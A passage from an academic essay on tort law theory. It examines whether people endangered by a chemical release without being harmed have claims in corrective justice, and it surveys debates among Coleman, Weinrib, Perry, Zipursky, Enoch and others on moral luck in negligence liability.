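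Wright would replace the test with one that holds a defendant liable for harm that occurs as one of the foreseeable risks of his conduct is realized, before the hazards it created have dissipated. He thinks this fits courts' decisions better than matching types of harm does. But a court must still identify the risks that made the conduct wrongful, so the problem of the total arises again.

The test concerns people who are already injured. For the healthy neighbours, Hurd and Moore's more important claim is that nobody has a right against risk. They argue that a risk measures what somebody does not know. An observer who knew everything would see ten neighbours who are certain to fall ill from the release and 990 who are certain not to. Exposing one of the 990 to a risk therefore does nothing to her. The managers are to blame for their carelessness, but they have wronged only the ten who fall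 ill.

On this version of the injury reading, the plant breached its duty to the ten on the day of the release, because it was already true that the release would make them ill. No one can know who the ten are until they fall ill. Hurd and Moore add that a duty not to injure guides the managers just as well as a duty not to endanger, since either way they must estimate how likely the release is to make people ill.

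But the fact that risk depends on knowledge does not imply that imposing a risk cannot wrong anyone. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and people can wrong each other by lying. To reach their conclusion, Hurd and Moore also need the premise that only what actually happens to a person can wrong her. The harmless trespass does not refute that premise, because someone did walk across the field.

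## Coleman and Weinrib on what corrective justice repairs, 1974 to 2012

Defenders of corrective justice have disagreed about whether a wrongdoer must repair the victim's loss or the wrong itself. On the first view, the healthy neighbours of the chemical plant have no claim until they lose something, while on the second they may have one from the day of the release. Jules Coleman, an American philosopher of law, and Ernest Weinrib, a law professor at the University of Toronto, argued over this from the early 1980s, and Coleman changed his mind during the debate.

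In 1974 Coleman remarked that people feel outrage at drunken and reckless drivers even when the drivers are not at fault in causing any harm. Adar and Perry quote the remark to support their guess that most people think a careless person wrongs those he endangers. Outrage is weak evidence for that, since people can be outraged at a driver without thinking that he has wronged anybody in particular. Under Coleman's later theory, the careless had to give up whatever they gained, but the people they merely endangered received nothing.

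### Cancelling gains and losses

Coleman argued that corrective justice requires cancelling wrongful gains and losses, a view he called the annulment thesis. If a thief takes $500, he has a wrongful gain and his victim has a wrongful loss, and returning the money cancels both. Accidents are harder to explain this way. A driver who looks away from the road and breaks a cyclist's leg has caused a large loss but has usually gained nothing from it.

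Sherwin explains in *Why Is Corrective Justice Just?* that Coleman's 1982 article distinguished the reason a victim should recover from the reason an injurer should pay. He argued that the victim should recover because she has suffered a wrongful loss, and the injurer should pay because he has made a wrongful gain. Coleman thought that corrective justice did not determine how the money reaches the victim.

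Gardner, in *Corrective Justice, Corrected*, lists some ways to cancel the gains and losses. Each gainer might repay the person he wronged. Someone might match each victim at random with a gainer whose gain is about the right size. Or all the gainers might pay into a pool from which all the victims draw. One arrangement may cost less to run than another, but each does corrective justice if it cancels the gains and losses.

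An at-fault pool for motorists would work like this. Suppose a hundred drivers are equally careless one evening, and one of them hits a cyclist, whose injuries cost her $100,000. If each driver pays in $1,000, the pool can compensate the cyclist in full, and the driver who hit her pays no more than the ninety-nine who got home without incident. Such a pool charges people for carelessness that hurt nobody. But the pedestrians whom the ninety-nine narrowly missed cannot draw on it, because they have lost nothing. (Strictly, the annulment thesis justifies charging a driver only for what he gained. If he was merely inattentive, he may have gained nothing, in which case the cyclist still has her claim, but the money has to come from somewhere else.)

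This made the thesis useful in the debate over no-fault insurance, which pays accident victims regardless of who was to blame. Coleman had originally developed the thesis for that debate. If justice requires only that someone make good the victims' losses, a state that replaces lawsuits with insurance does not treat them unjustly. The thesis still differed from a general scheme for sharing wealth fairly. It required annulling the gain of a thief who stole from the rich and gave to the poor, even if he had improved the distribution of wealth.

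On this view, the chemical plant has a gain to give up on the day of the release, because it saved $2 million by leaving out the filter, whether or not anyone falls ill. A fine would cancel that gain just as well as a lawsuit would. The neighbours have no losses to cancel until about ten of them fall ill. Their wrongful losses will then come to $10 million, which the plant, the state or a fund might cover. Since the plant gained only $2 million, the thesis gives no reason why the plant in particular should pay the other $8 million. The 990 who stay healthy never acquire a claim.

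### From annulment to a duty of repair

Weinrib objected that the annulment thesis broke the connection between the injurer and the victim. Weinrib (2001), in *Correlativity, Personality, and the Emerging Consensus on Corrective Justice*, restates an example he first used in 1983. Suppose Ann wrongfully injures Bob, and Carl, in another town, wrongfully injures Dora to the same extent. The annulment thesis gives no reason why Bob should not recover from Carl, and Dora from Ann, since both losses would disappear. But Bob's complaint is that Ann injured him, and Carl had no part in that injury.

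If Bob's claim does not depend on who hurt him, it is hard to see why it should depend on anyone having hurt him. His broken leg becomes a misfortune like earthquake damage, which the community may have a duty to relieve but no particular person has a duty to repair. Relieving misfortune is a task for distributive justice, so the annulment thesis no longer preserved the distinction between corrective and distributive justice that Coleman had relied on.

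Coleman came to accept this. In July 1990 he presented a draft defence of the annulment thesis to a group of philosophers in Oxford, and their objections persuaded him to give it up. Gardner, who was there, names Joseph Raz and Stephen Perry (not the Perry of Adar and Perry) as the main objectors, though he says he cannot remember exactly what they said.

In *The Practice of Corrective Justice* (1995), Coleman explained the change by asking who has a reason to act. When a hurricane destroys a town, everyone in the wider community has a reason to help, although nobody caused the damage. When a man promises to meet a friend for lunch, only he has a reason to turn up because of that promise, and if the friend loses something by relying on him, he may have to make up the loss. Coleman now thought that the duty to repair an injury was like the duty to keep a promise, in that it falls on a particular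 person because of what he did. The annulment thesis had required that wrongful losses be eliminated, but not that the injurer eliminate them.

Simons, in *Jules Coleman and Corrective Justice in Tort Law*, doubts that this distinguishes corrective from distributive justice, since a parent has a special duty to divide things fairly among her own children. But he accepts that duties of corrective justice depend on what the injurer did, whereas a natural disaster can create duties of distributive justice.

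Coleman's critics proposed instead that a wrongdoer must annul the wrong rather than the loss, a view Coleman called the relational conception. He did not adopt it either, because it left the loss out. As Simons explains, a person who has to repair a wrong might be able to do so by apologising or accepting punishment, and he might have something to repair even if his negligence had hurt nobody. Coleman counted both implications as defects because he wanted a theory that explained why injurers pay for injuries. The second implication, however, makes the view attractive in the case of the healthy neighbours.

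In *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), Coleman combined the two views into what he called the mixed conception, which holds that a person has a duty to repair the wrongful losses for which he is responsible. Postema points out in *Risks, Wrongs, and Responsibility* that this duty concerns the victim's loss and not the wrong, so corrective justice has nothing to do with blame or punishment. He also notes that the duty does not cover losses that are merely unfortunate, or wrongful losses for which somebody else is responsible.

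A loss can be wrongful in two ways. It may result from unjustified conduct that sets back a legitimate interest. In Postema's example, a pizza parlour goes out of business. The owner's loss is wrongful if a competitor spread false rumours about the kitchen, but not if the competitor made better pizza. A loss may also be wrongful because someone infringed a right, even with good reason. A backpacker who breaks into a cabin to survive a storm acts rightly, but he still has to pay for the door he damaged.

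Coleman also kept part of the annulment thesis. He thought that another person could discharge the injurer's duty, much as a friend can pay off a debt. A state that compensated accident victims in full, through a scheme like New Zealand's, would leave them with nothing to claim from their injurers. Sherwin infers that Coleman still cared more that the victim was paid than that the wrongdoer paid. This seems right, and it explains why the mixed conception offers so little to a person who has been wronged but needs no payment.

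The mixed conception improves the position of the ten neighbours who will fall ill. Each would have a claim against the plant itself for her whole loss, however little the plant saved. The healthy neighbours would have no claim as long as they had lost nothing. A neighbour who pays $300 for a yearly scan is harder to classify. She has lost money, but Coleman also required that a loss fall within the risks that made the conduct faulty. The release was careless because it might cause a disease, and one could argue either way about whether the cost of screening for the disease falls within that risk.

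Coleman acknowledged in 1995 that his account still needed an analysis of what counts as a loss. If having worse odds is itself a loss, the plant has caused a thousand wrongful losses and owes repair to every neighbour today. The mixed conception therefore excludes the healthy neighbours only if a separate argument shows that they have lost nothing.

Simons's conclusion suits the neighbours better. He thinks the two halves of the mixed conception do not fit together. The annulment half explains why losses need repair but not why only wrongful ones do, and the relational half explains why the wrongdoer must act but not why he must make good a loss. Simons would keep only the relational half for cases of fault. On his account, a careless person's primary duty is to avoid careless conduct, not to compensate for harm. Several secondary duties could then be consistent with corrective justice,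 including a duty to pay for creating a risk and a duty to obey an injunction. If he is right, corrective justice does not by itself require a loss. But anyone applying his account to the neighbours still has to show that the plant's carelessness wronged each of them, not just that it was wrong.

### One injustice, done and suffered

Weinrib begins with the lawsuit instead of with gains and losses. When a court orders the plant to pay a sick neighbour $1 million, it makes a single judgment that the plant is liable *to her* and that her entitlement is *against the plant*. It does not decide separately that the plant should lose $1 million and that the neighbour should receive the same amount.

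Weinrib argues that because liability responds to an injustice, the injustice must have the same form as the liability. The plant and the neighbour are the doer and the sufferer of a single injustice, just as a seller and a buyer are the parties to a single sale. He calls this relation correlativity.

Correlativity limits the reasons a court may give for its decision, because the plaintiff must win for the same reason that the defendant loses. The plant's wealth is a reason to take money from it but not to give the money to this neighbour, so a court cannot rely on it. Nor can a court rely on the neighbour's poverty, which is a reason to give her money but not to take it from this plant. Posner has trouble explaining why damages should go to the victim because of the same problem, since deterrence requires only that the plant pay somebody. Weinrib also rejects strict liability, which he thinks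 concerns only the plaintiff's injury, and a standard of care that excuses anyone who did his honest best, which concerns only the defendant. The farmer with the smouldering hayrick could not make his neighbour's safety depend on his own intelligence.

Weinrib identifies a right and the duty not to interfere with it as the pair of ideas with the form that corrective justice requires. The duty that the defendant broke must be grounded in the plaintiff's own right. This is why he admires Cardozo's opinion in *Palsgraf*, which did not let Mrs Palsgraf win on the basis of someone else's right.

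Weinrib admits that correlativity does little to settle which rights people have. To answer that question, he turns to an idea from Immanuel Kant and G. W. F. Hegel that he calls personality. Tort law treats people as able to choose and pursue purposes, but does not require them to pursue any particular purpose, however good. A stranger who could save a drowning person but only watches commits no tort. Weinrib infers that rights in tort exist to protect a person's control over the things through which she acts, such as her body and her property, rather than to promote anyone's welfare. The corresponding duties are duties not to interfere with those things. He insists that one can accept this without accepting all of Kant's philosophy, because he arrives at it by asking what existing law presupposes.

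### Gains and losses without any money

Weinrib still had to account for Aristotle's description of corrective justice as taking a gain from one party and returning it to the other. Coleman had abandoned this view because careless injurers often gain nothing. In *The Gains and Losses of Corrective Justice*, Weinrib (1994) replies that Coleman and others had measured the gain from the wrong starting point. A *material* gain or loss is the difference between what a person has now and what he had before. A *normative* gain or loss, which often differs from the material one, is the difference between what he has now and what he ought to have under the norm that governs the two parties' dealings.

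| What happens | Material result | Normative result |
|---|---|---|
| A careless driver injures a pedestrian | The driver gains nothing | The driver has a gain, because he broke the norm at her expense |
| Someone paves another person's driveway by mistake, without the owner's knowledge | The owner gains a driveway | The owner has no gain and owes nothing |
| A trespasser crosses a field and leaves no trace | The owner loses nothing | The owner has a loss, for which a court may award nominal damages |
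| Someone injures another person without fault | The injured person has a loss | The injured person has no loss and usually no claim |

Weinrib argues that a gain and a loss can be correlative only if both are material or both are normative. He relies on a principle from Aristotle's *Rhetoric* that whatever is true of one side of a correlative pair is true of the other. Aristotle's example is a tax contractor who said that if it was not disgraceful to sell the taxes, it could not be disgraceful to buy them.

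Gain and loss cannot both be purely material, because nobody can say what a person has lost without first deciding what was his. If a person's resources include his freedom to act as he likes, a court that restrains an industrial plant to protect its neighbours imposes a new loss on the plant's owner, which would itself call for correction, and so on without end. Aristotle also says that corrective justice restores the parties' equality. If he meant equality of wealth, a poor man run over by a rich man could not use corrective justice, since the two were never equal. Weinrib concludes that the equality is one of right, and that "gain" and "loss" are old words for breaking a duty and having one's right infringed.

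This deals with Coleman's difficulty, but it means that the injurer's gain no longer explains anything. In 1987 Weinrib had tried to quantify that gain. By Sherwin's account, he argued that a person who acts negligently gains the cost of removing the risk, and that when the risk later turns into an injury, his gain becomes the amount needed to undo the injury. On that view, the plant's gain would rise from $2 million to $10 million as its neighbours fell ill, although it received nothing in the meantime. Sherwin calls this "alchemy". The 1994 version avoids the problem by no longer treating the gain as a quantity that exists apart from the wrong. The plant then has to pay because it infringed the neighbour's right, and saying that it also "gained" only restates the infringement.

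### Why there has to be a sufferer

Weinrib treats negligence as a single sequence that begins when the defendant exposes others to an unreasonable risk and ends when that risk results in injury. Each element of the tort concerns both parties. The court judges the risk by its possible effects on other people. The defendant owes the duty to a foreseeable group that includes the plaintiff. The injury must come from the danger that made the conduct careless, so that the plaintiff suffers the same wrong that the defendant committed.

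On the day of the release, the sequence is incomplete. In *The Idea of Private Law* (1995), which Adar and Perry quote, Weinrib says that without an injury "there is no sufferer to whom the actor is liable". The plant acted unreasonably, and a regulator may have good reason to punish it. But corrective justice deals with an injustice that one person did and another suffered, and Weinrib thinks nobody has suffered this one yet.

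He accepts that it is a matter of luck which neighbours fall ill, and that this can look morally arbitrary, a feature of his theory that Jeremy Waldron later criticised. But he thinks the injury is necessary because it distinguishes the victim of what the plant did from the rest of the thousand people who faced the same danger.

On Weinrib's view, the plant faces about ten claims of $1 million and no others. The view is harsh if the disease has a background rate of 2%. Of the thirty neighbours who fall ill, the plant has wronged ten, and the other twenty are only unlucky. Paying each of the thirty a third of her loss would cost the plant the right total, but it would compensate twenty people the plant did not make ill and leave the other ten two-thirds short. Weinrib's view supports refusing that compromise, even if nobody can then prove her case and the plant pays nothing.

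### Whether the duty is link enough

Adar and Perry object that Weinrib does not need an injury to connect the parties, because the duty of care already connects them. The plant owed a duty to its neighbours and not to people on the other side of the world. If the harm requirement is meant to distinguish the plant's victims from everyone else, the duty does this before anyone falls ill. They add that Weinrib relies on the duty for this purpose when he discusses *Palsgraf*. They think harm should be a condition for receiving compensation, not for having a claim.

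Correlativity requires two parties to each claim, but it does not limit the number of claims. If a careless driver hits a bus and injures forty passengers, the driver has done an injustice to each of them. The plant could in principle have likewise done an injustice to each of a thousand endangered neighbours.

Weinrib's best answer is that a link between two people becomes an injustice only when one infringes the other's right. A borrower whose loan is due on Friday is linked to the lender on Wednesday, but he has not wronged her. On Weinrib's account, negligence law protects a person's right to her body and property. A neighbour who stays healthy has had the full use of her body throughout, so the plant has endangered her body without interfering with it. Worse odds for some years might have set back her welfare, but Weinrib denies that welfare is the ground of rights in tort.

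The borrower differs from the plant, however, because on Wednesday he has not broken any duty. Weinrib describes the plant's duty as one not to create the risk, and the plant broke that duty on the day of the release. If the neighbour's right is a right not to be injured, the plant can break its duty to her without violating her right. This is awkward for a theory that treats the duty and the right as correlative.

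He can avoid the difficulty by adopting the injury reading of the duty of care. Talk of a duty not to create the risk would then be shorthand for the part of the duty that a careful person can act on. Right and duty would match again, but he would have to give up the claim that the harm requirement follows from correlativity, because a duty not to endanger people would match a right not to be endangered equally well. Correlativity requires right and duty to match, but it doesn't determine which matching pair the law should recognise.

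The choice therefore depends on personality, and Weinrib's remarks support both answers. His emphasis on control over one's body favours a right against injury only. But he also objects to rules that let one party set the terms for both, and the plant's managers did this when they decided how much danger all thousand of their neighbours would live with. Weinrib wrote in 1987 that in acting negligently "the defendant treats and the plaintiff is treated unequally", and in 1995 that refusing to reduce one's risks treats the world as "a dumping ground". Adar and Perry cite both passages for their own side, and both passages describe something that also happens to people who do not fall ill.

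### Rights without damage

Weinrib's account of normative loss makes it harder to defend the claim that there is no sufferer without an injury, if "injury" means damage. For Weinrib, an owner suffers a loss even when someone crosses their field harmlessly, so a person can be a sufferer, in his sense, without being harmed.

Whether the healthy neighbour has suffered a normative loss depends on how one states the norm. Weinrib describes it as a norm against negligent *injuring*, and under that norm she has everything she is due. If it is a norm against negligent *endangering*, she was due a reasonable degree of safety and got less, so she suffered a normative loss on the day of the release. Weinrib's framework allows either norm. Canadian judges who draw on his work have nonetheless treated it as a reason to reject claims for exposure alone.

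If the neighbour did have such a right, Weinrib's approach would not support paying her $10,000. He thinks that courts measure damages by how much the infringement reduced the plaintiff's welfare, even though welfare is not the reason for the right. If she never falls ill, worries or pays for a scan, the reduction is zero unless the risk itself counts as a loss, and the court should award a token sum. But he also wrote in *The Idea of Private Law* that vindicating a right includes preventing its violation as well as reversing it. A neighbour who sues while the release is still going on could thus ask for an injunction to stop it, based on her existing right not to be injured. She would still have to show that the danger to her was great enough to justify the injunction.

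### The "emerging consensus"

By 2001 Weinrib believed the main argument was over. He counted Coleman, Stephen Perry, Arthur Ripstein and Martin Stone as accepting correlativity, although Coleman and Perry had once rejected it and Ripstein and Stone still rejected personality. He expected refinements but no radical revisions.

His evidence about Coleman is fairly strong. Coleman now included a special relationship between the parties in the common core of all theories of corrective justice. He also criticised Learned Hand's formula for making the victim's security depend on the value that the injurer places on his own liberty. Under the formula, for example, whether the plant's neighbours have a claim depends on the price of the filter, although the danger to them is the same whatever the filter costs. Like Cardozo, Coleman required the plaintiff's loss to come from the risk that made the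 conduct faulty.

But Weinrib openly judged everyone else's theory by the standard of his own. Only six years earlier, Coleman had listed disagreements about what makes a person responsible, whether losses have to be wrongful and what makes conduct wrongful. He thought these disagreements helped to explain why lawyers found economic theories more persuasive. Some of them remained in 2001. Weinrib noted that his own theory could not accommodate the backpacker who must pay for the cabin door although he did nothing wrong. The two theories also differ on Steenberg's trip across the Jacques' field. Weinrib can explain the dollar that the jury awarded, because Steenberg infringed a right. Under Coleman's duty to repair wrongful losses, Steenberg has nothing to repair, unless one follows Justice Bablitch and calls the infringement itself a loss.

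Gardner reopened part of the argument in 2012. He agreed with Coleman's move away from some parts of the annulment thesis, but not with his reasons. Coleman had said that the thesis could not distinguish corrective from distributive justice. Gardner answered with an example about two children and a cake cut into unequal slices. A parent might give first choice to the child whose sibling grabbed and ate the better slice yesterday, or to the child who missed his choice yesterday because he was visiting his grandparents. The annulment thesis classes the first decision as corrective and the second as distributive, so it does draw a distinction. Coleman needed to explain why that distinction was not worth drawing. Weinrib's example of Ann and Bob does this better, since it depends on who owes what to whom and not on how the result is classified.

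Another of Gardner's examples bears more directly on risk. An enemy attacks a man in such a way that one of them must lose his sight. While the outcome is still open, many people would say that the attacker should be the one to go blind, because he created the situation. The victim fails to save himself and goes blind. The same principle now seems to require the attacker to bear the costs of the victim's blindness, so it applies both before and after the injury. Gardner believes that corrective and distributive justice are distinct, and he uses the example to show how hard it is to draw the line between them. Stephen Perry answers that once the injury has happened, there is no longer any reason to consider only these two people when deciding who should bear the loss.

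Gardner does not apply the example to negligence, but it suggests a claim that healthy neighbours might make. Suppose that a $500 treatment, given within a month of exposure, would remove each neighbour's risk. Unless someone pays the $500,000 to treat them all, about ten will fall ill. It would be strange if the plant had to pay $10 million when nobody was treated, but the neighbours had to buy the treatment themselves because the plant had not yet hurt them. The neighbours' right not to be injured is enough to explain why the plant should pay to prevent the injury, so the argument does not need a right against risk. It would not help a neighbour whose danger has already passed, because she no longer has an injury to prevent.

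## Luck in outcomes and responsibility for them, 1976 to 2020

Weinrib accepts that luck determines which of the chemical plant's neighbours fall ill. Luck also affects how much a careless person has to pay, and several philosophers and lawyers have argued that this makes the harm requirement unfair to defendants. Because their argument compares two equally careless people, it needs further premises to support anyone's complaint about being put in danger.

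In 1976 the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published papers in the same journal volume, both called "Moral Luck". Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than a passenger would, and Williams called this feeling agent-regret. He thought that people would have doubts about a driver who got over it too easily. Voyiakis (2020), in *Moral luck, responsibility, and systems of tort liability*, stresses that this claim is modest, since Williams did not say that the driver deserves blame or owes anyone money.

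In Nagel's example, as quoted in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* (Keating 2006), a driver is slightly negligent because he has not had his brakes checked recently. If a child runs into the road and the bad brakes contribute to her death, he will blame himself for the death, but if no child appears, he will have only the overdue brake check to regret. His negligence is the same in both cases, and he has no control over whether a child runs into the road.

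These reactions conflict with the control principle, which holds that people are responsible only for what is under their control. Nagel saw that the principle, applied consistently, excludes not only outcome luck, meaning luck in what results from an act, but also luck in people's characters and in the situations they face. Enoch (2008), in *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice*, uses the example of a judge who takes bribes and another who would have taken them but never received an offer. He accepts that a person who rejects outcome luck has no good reason to tolerate the other kinds. Nagel worried that if people are not responsible for anything luck affects, they may be responsible for almost nothing.

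### Fate and Fortune

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron applied the problem to tort law in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (1995). In his example, two drivers named Fate and Fortune pass through a shopping district, and each glances at an advertisement for a shoe sale. Fortune looks back at the road and drives on. Fate does not notice that the traffic has slowed and hits a motorcyclist named Hurt, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Hurt sues for $5 million, enough to bankrupt Fate, while Fortune owes nothing.

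Many drivers are careless without causing harm. According to a 1970 US Department of Transportation study cited by Keating, even a "good" driver in Washington, D.C., one with no accident in five years, made at least nine errors in an average five minutes of driving.

Baker (2008), in *Liability Insurance, Moral Luck, and Auto Accidents*, finds two complaints in Waldron's story of two equally careless drivers. Fate owes a debt far out of proportion to his fault, and Fortune owes nothing for the same fault. One answer to the second complaint is that the law treated the drivers equally because it exposed them to the same lottery. If one in a thousand drivers who glance away hits someone and owes $5 million, each of the thousand faced an expected cost of $5,000. Waldron adapted this answer from David Lewis's idea of a punishment lottery but thought it barely worked. The winners merely avoid a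 loss, whereas the loser is ruined, and Waldron doubted that drivers would choose such a lottery given an alternative. He preferred a no-fault compensation fund.

Christopher Schroeder, an American law professor, also objects to making liability depend on results, but he thinks careless people should pay for the risks they impose. Waldron and Schroeder agree that Fate should not pay more than Fortune just because Hurt was in the way.

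The law already limits the role of luck somewhat. Herstein, in *Legal Luck*, points out that a defendant usually pays only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and that someone who can foresee a harm can often make it less likely. Exceptions include the "thin skull" rule, under which a person who slightly injures a haemophiliac may have to pay for all the bleeding. Herstein's point shows that Fate had more control over the accident than the word "luck" suggests, but Fortune had just as much control, so the point does not justify treating them differently.

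### Credit, blame and the duty to repair

Tony Honoré, a legal philosopher at Oxford, defended responsibility for outcomes as part of what it means to be a person who acts. In *Responsibility and Fault* (1999), he argued that someone who acts takes on certain risks, so he can be responsible for a result through bad luck rather than fault. People expect credit when their choices turn out well, even when they had some luck, and Honoré thought that they must accept bad results on the same terms. He compared acting to betting, and argued that holding people responsible in this way is fair to anyone competent enough to win more often than he loses. Without it, he thought, nobody would have a record of achievements and failures of his own.

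Honoré's argument makes it plausible that Fate should regard Hurt's injury as part of his own history, but it is less convincing as a reason for him to pay $5 million. A gardener whose roses please the whole street gets credit for them but has no legal right to payment from her neighbours. If good outcomes are usually treated this way, the matching treatment of bad outcomes would be discredit without a legal duty to pay. The bet is also fair only on average, since forty years of arriving safely at work do not make up for one ruinous judgment. Honoré himself treated legal liability as a further question, to be answered after deciding who is responsible.

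Stephen Perry took up that further question in a series of papers, including Perry (1992), *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law*. He narrowed Honoré's idea by holding people responsible only for outcomes they could have foreseen and avoided. If a man flicks a light switch and a wiring fault that nobody could have known about electrocutes his neighbour, he has caused the death, but on Perry's account he is not responsible for it. Fate is responsible for Hurt's injury because he could have foreseen a collision and prevented it by watching the road.

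This cannot be enough to make Fate pay, because Hurt also meets Perry's conditions. He could have foreseen that motorcyclists get hit, and he could have stayed at home. Perry concluded that outcome responsibility identifies the people among whom a loss should fall, and that choosing between them requires a further reason. Here that reason is fault, since Fate was careless and Hurt was not. Perry had criticised Coleman's mixed conception on similar grounds. He argued that Coleman's reason for requiring repair did not depend on the character of the injurer's conduct, so it would make people strictly liable for all the reasonably direct results of their voluntary acts.

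Perry's account explains how the law can treat Fate and Fortune differently without regarding Fate as the worse man. The law requires Fate to pay because there is a loss, he is connected to it, and Hurt has a stronger case than he does for not bearing it. Steel says in *Culpability and Compensation* that liability to compensate in English private law depends at most on responsibility for an outcome, not on moral culpability. If so, proving that the two drivers are equally blameworthy does not show that they should be equally liable.

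This does not show that Perry has removed the unfairness. Fortune would have met all of Perry's conditions if the traffic had slowed a few seconds earlier. Perry starts with a loss that somebody has to bear and asks who among those responsible should bear it. Waldron would reply that a public fund could bear it instead. Perry's approach also offers nothing to the healthy neighbours, because outcome responsibility requires an outcome. The plant's managers could foresee the disease and could have prevented it, but there is no loss to allocate until somebody falls ill, unless the risk is itself a loss.

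### What Fate did and Fortune did not do

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky deny that the law treats like cases differently. In *Tort Law and Moral Luck* (2007), they distinguish luck in whether carelessness causes damage, and how much, from luck in whether a person manages to meet the law's standard of care. The farmer whose best efforts with his hayrick fell short of what the court required had bad luck of the second kind. Goldberg and Zipursky defend both kinds and describe the first as a natural feature of a body of law that lets people who have been wronged seek redress.

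Zipursky (2008), in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck*, develops the defence by separating two senses of "responsible". The first concerns how far an act expresses a person's faults, and in this respect Fate and Fortune are equal. The second concerns whether an event was something the person did. Fate broke Hurt's back, and Fortune did nothing like it. Zipursky argues that a lawsuit responds to what the defendant did to the plaintiff, so the second sense matters as much as the first.

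On this view, Waldron's puzzle arises from confusing two duties. Fortune broke a duty to avoid careless driving, which Zipursky calls a duty of non-injuriousness. Fate also broke a duty of non-injury, the duty not to injure someone carelessly, and this is the duty whose breach gives a person a claim. Zipursky thinks Honoré and Perry were wrong to describe Fate as responsible for an outcome. Fate is responsible for an act, and the act extends as far as Hurt's broken back. (Ripstein, in his essay "Closing the Gap", defends the law on related grounds.)

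Gardner (2001), in *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts*, argues that a duty can be coherent even if a person can keep it by luck, and he distinguishes an obligation to succeed from an obligation to try. A drunk driver who happens to meet nobody has fulfilled an obligation not to injure, while a person who wraps a friend in cotton wool and sets off an unheard-of allergy has broken it, however careful she was. An obligation not to injure also doesn't require endless precautions, because after a certain point more care makes an accident no less likely, and eventually it makes one more likely. For example, tightrope walkers benefit from placing their feet with great care, but people crossing hot coals should probably just keep moving.

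Gardner counts the legal duty of care as an obligation to try. Fate and Fortune both broke it, despite Fortune's luck. Zipursky's duty of non-injury combines an obligation to try with an obligation to succeed, since a person breaks it only if he fails to take care *and* somebody gets hurt.

Zipursky has the stronger argument on whether the law is coherent, because it is not arbitrary to hold one man liable for an injury and not hold another liable for an injury that never happened. But an opponent of outcome luck can accept this description of the law and still object that the difference between what Fate did and what Fortune did was outside their control. Zipursky says he discusses tort law to show how its concepts fit together, and he leaves for later whether they should matter so much.

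Zipursky's reply also assumes the injury reading of the duty of care. He accepts that careless driving breaches a duty even when it hurts nobody. If that duty is owed to nearby pedestrians, they might be entitled to a lesser remedy than compensation, such as a token sum or an order to stop. He rules this out by holding that only a breach of the duty of non-injury wrongs anyone in tort, which defenders of the risk reading dispute.

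### Taking responsibility

Enoch rejects moral luck altogether. In his view, two people alike in everything under their control must be equally blameworthy. He grants that he cannot prove this to someone who does not already find it plausible, and he uses it as a premise for an argument about law. If Fate is no more to blame than Fortune, the law has at least some reason not to treat him worse, although other reasons may outweigh it. Herstein objects that a difference in legal status sometimes affects nobody's interests, as when a right is too much trouble to enforce, but a $5 million judgment does affect the defendant's interests.

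Enoch also thinks it makes no moral difference in itself whether the state brings about a result or merely allows it. If so, the state cannot excuse itself by saying that luck, not the law, put Hurt in a wheelchair. Enoch concludes that there is some reason for luck of any kind, whether the victim's or the defendant's, to have no legal consequences.

He nevertheless thinks Williams was right about the lorry driver's regret. Enoch's *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011) distinguishes being responsible for something from taking responsibility for it. Taking responsibility resembles promising, in that a person uses a power to change what he has to answer for. The driver was not responsible for the child's death, but he can take responsibility for it, and sometimes he ought to. In *Tort Liability and Taking Responsibility* (2014), Enoch asks whether a society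 that replaced tort law with an insurance pool would lack anything of moral value. He finds most of what corrective justice theorists say on this unconvincing, but he tentatively answers yes, because tort liability may help people take responsibility.

Voyiakis doubts that the law can do this well. Enoch believes that people should take responsibility occasionally, and it is hard to design a legal power that people will use only occasionally. Once some drivers have used it, others may come under pressure to do the same. Voyiakis also suggests that a good public scheme could make the practice less important, much as safety features in cars have made it less important to be a skilful driver. New Zealand's accident scheme might then show people something about what they need to feel responsible for. (Enoch's own suggestion for New Zealand is a formal way to apologise.)

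Even if Enoch is right, the power belongs to the person who did the harm. The people Fortune nearly hit cannot exercise it for him, so it gives them no claim.

Enoch mentions that critics of moral luck can also look for the psychological causes of people's reactions and see whether those causes make the reactions unreliable. Williams and Nagel relied largely on their own sense of how drivers feel and how others judge them. Baker can imagine a driver who hears about an accident and blames himself for his own carelessness as much as the driver who caused it does. But he also thinks an accident could lead a driver to judge himself more harshly by making him notice the risk he had been taking. In that case, the accident may have taught him something about his conduct without making it worse.

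### What drivers actually pay

Waldron left insurance out of his argument because he reasoned that if tort liability is fair only when people insure against it, there may be better ways to achieve the same result. Baker replies that nobody has ever run a working system of liability for car accidents without insurance, so Waldron compared a no-fault scheme with something that has never existed.

Baker studied how insurance changes the position of American drivers like Fate, using standard policies, state requirements, pricing and his earlier field research in Florida and Connecticut. Nearly every state required drivers to insure, though often for only $25,000 per injured person and $50,000 per accident. Middle-class drivers commonly carried $100,000 and $300,000. Accident lawyers reported that individual defendants almost never paid anything themselves, even when the injuries were worth far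 more than the policy covered. Insurers settled most claims by rules of thumb, usually without a formal admission of fault, and some drivers never learned whether the other person had filed a claim.

Careless drivers who hurt nobody also paid, through their premiums. But premiums depended only loosely on how carelessly people drove, and more on factors such as where they kept their cars. Drivers who had caused accidents paid somewhat more afterwards. Many defendants feared a ruinous judgment because they did not know how unlikely it was. Baker found that three groups were more likely to pay something themselves: drunk drivers, wealthy people who had bought too little insurance, and some drivers who had killed or very severely injured someone. Even they typically paid much less than the amount their insurance didn't cover.

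The finding that defendants rarely pay comes from qualitative research in two states. Baker notes that researchers had tested it quantitatively only for medical malpractice, where it held up. That gives some reason to expect the same result for drivers, because doctors are richer than most drivers and so more attractive to sue.

His study answers much of the complaint that a moment's carelessness ruins people like Fate, but it is less reassuring about Hurt. If Fate has a $100,000 policy and pays nothing more, Hurt receives 2% of his $5 million and must rely on his own insurance or public benefits for the rest. Much of the bad luck then falls on Hurt instead of Fate. Baker thinks that victims' luck deserves more attention from philosophers than drivers' luck. A person whom a careful driver injures gets nothing under a fault system, however serious the injury.

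Keating prefers to deal with both kinds of luck by holding businesses and other organised activities strictly liable for the accidents they regularly cause. A trucking company that pays for all its accidents can spread the cost over every journey, so much less depends on which driver happens to hit a child. The company would still be liable only when an accident occurs.

### Sparing Fate or charging Fortune

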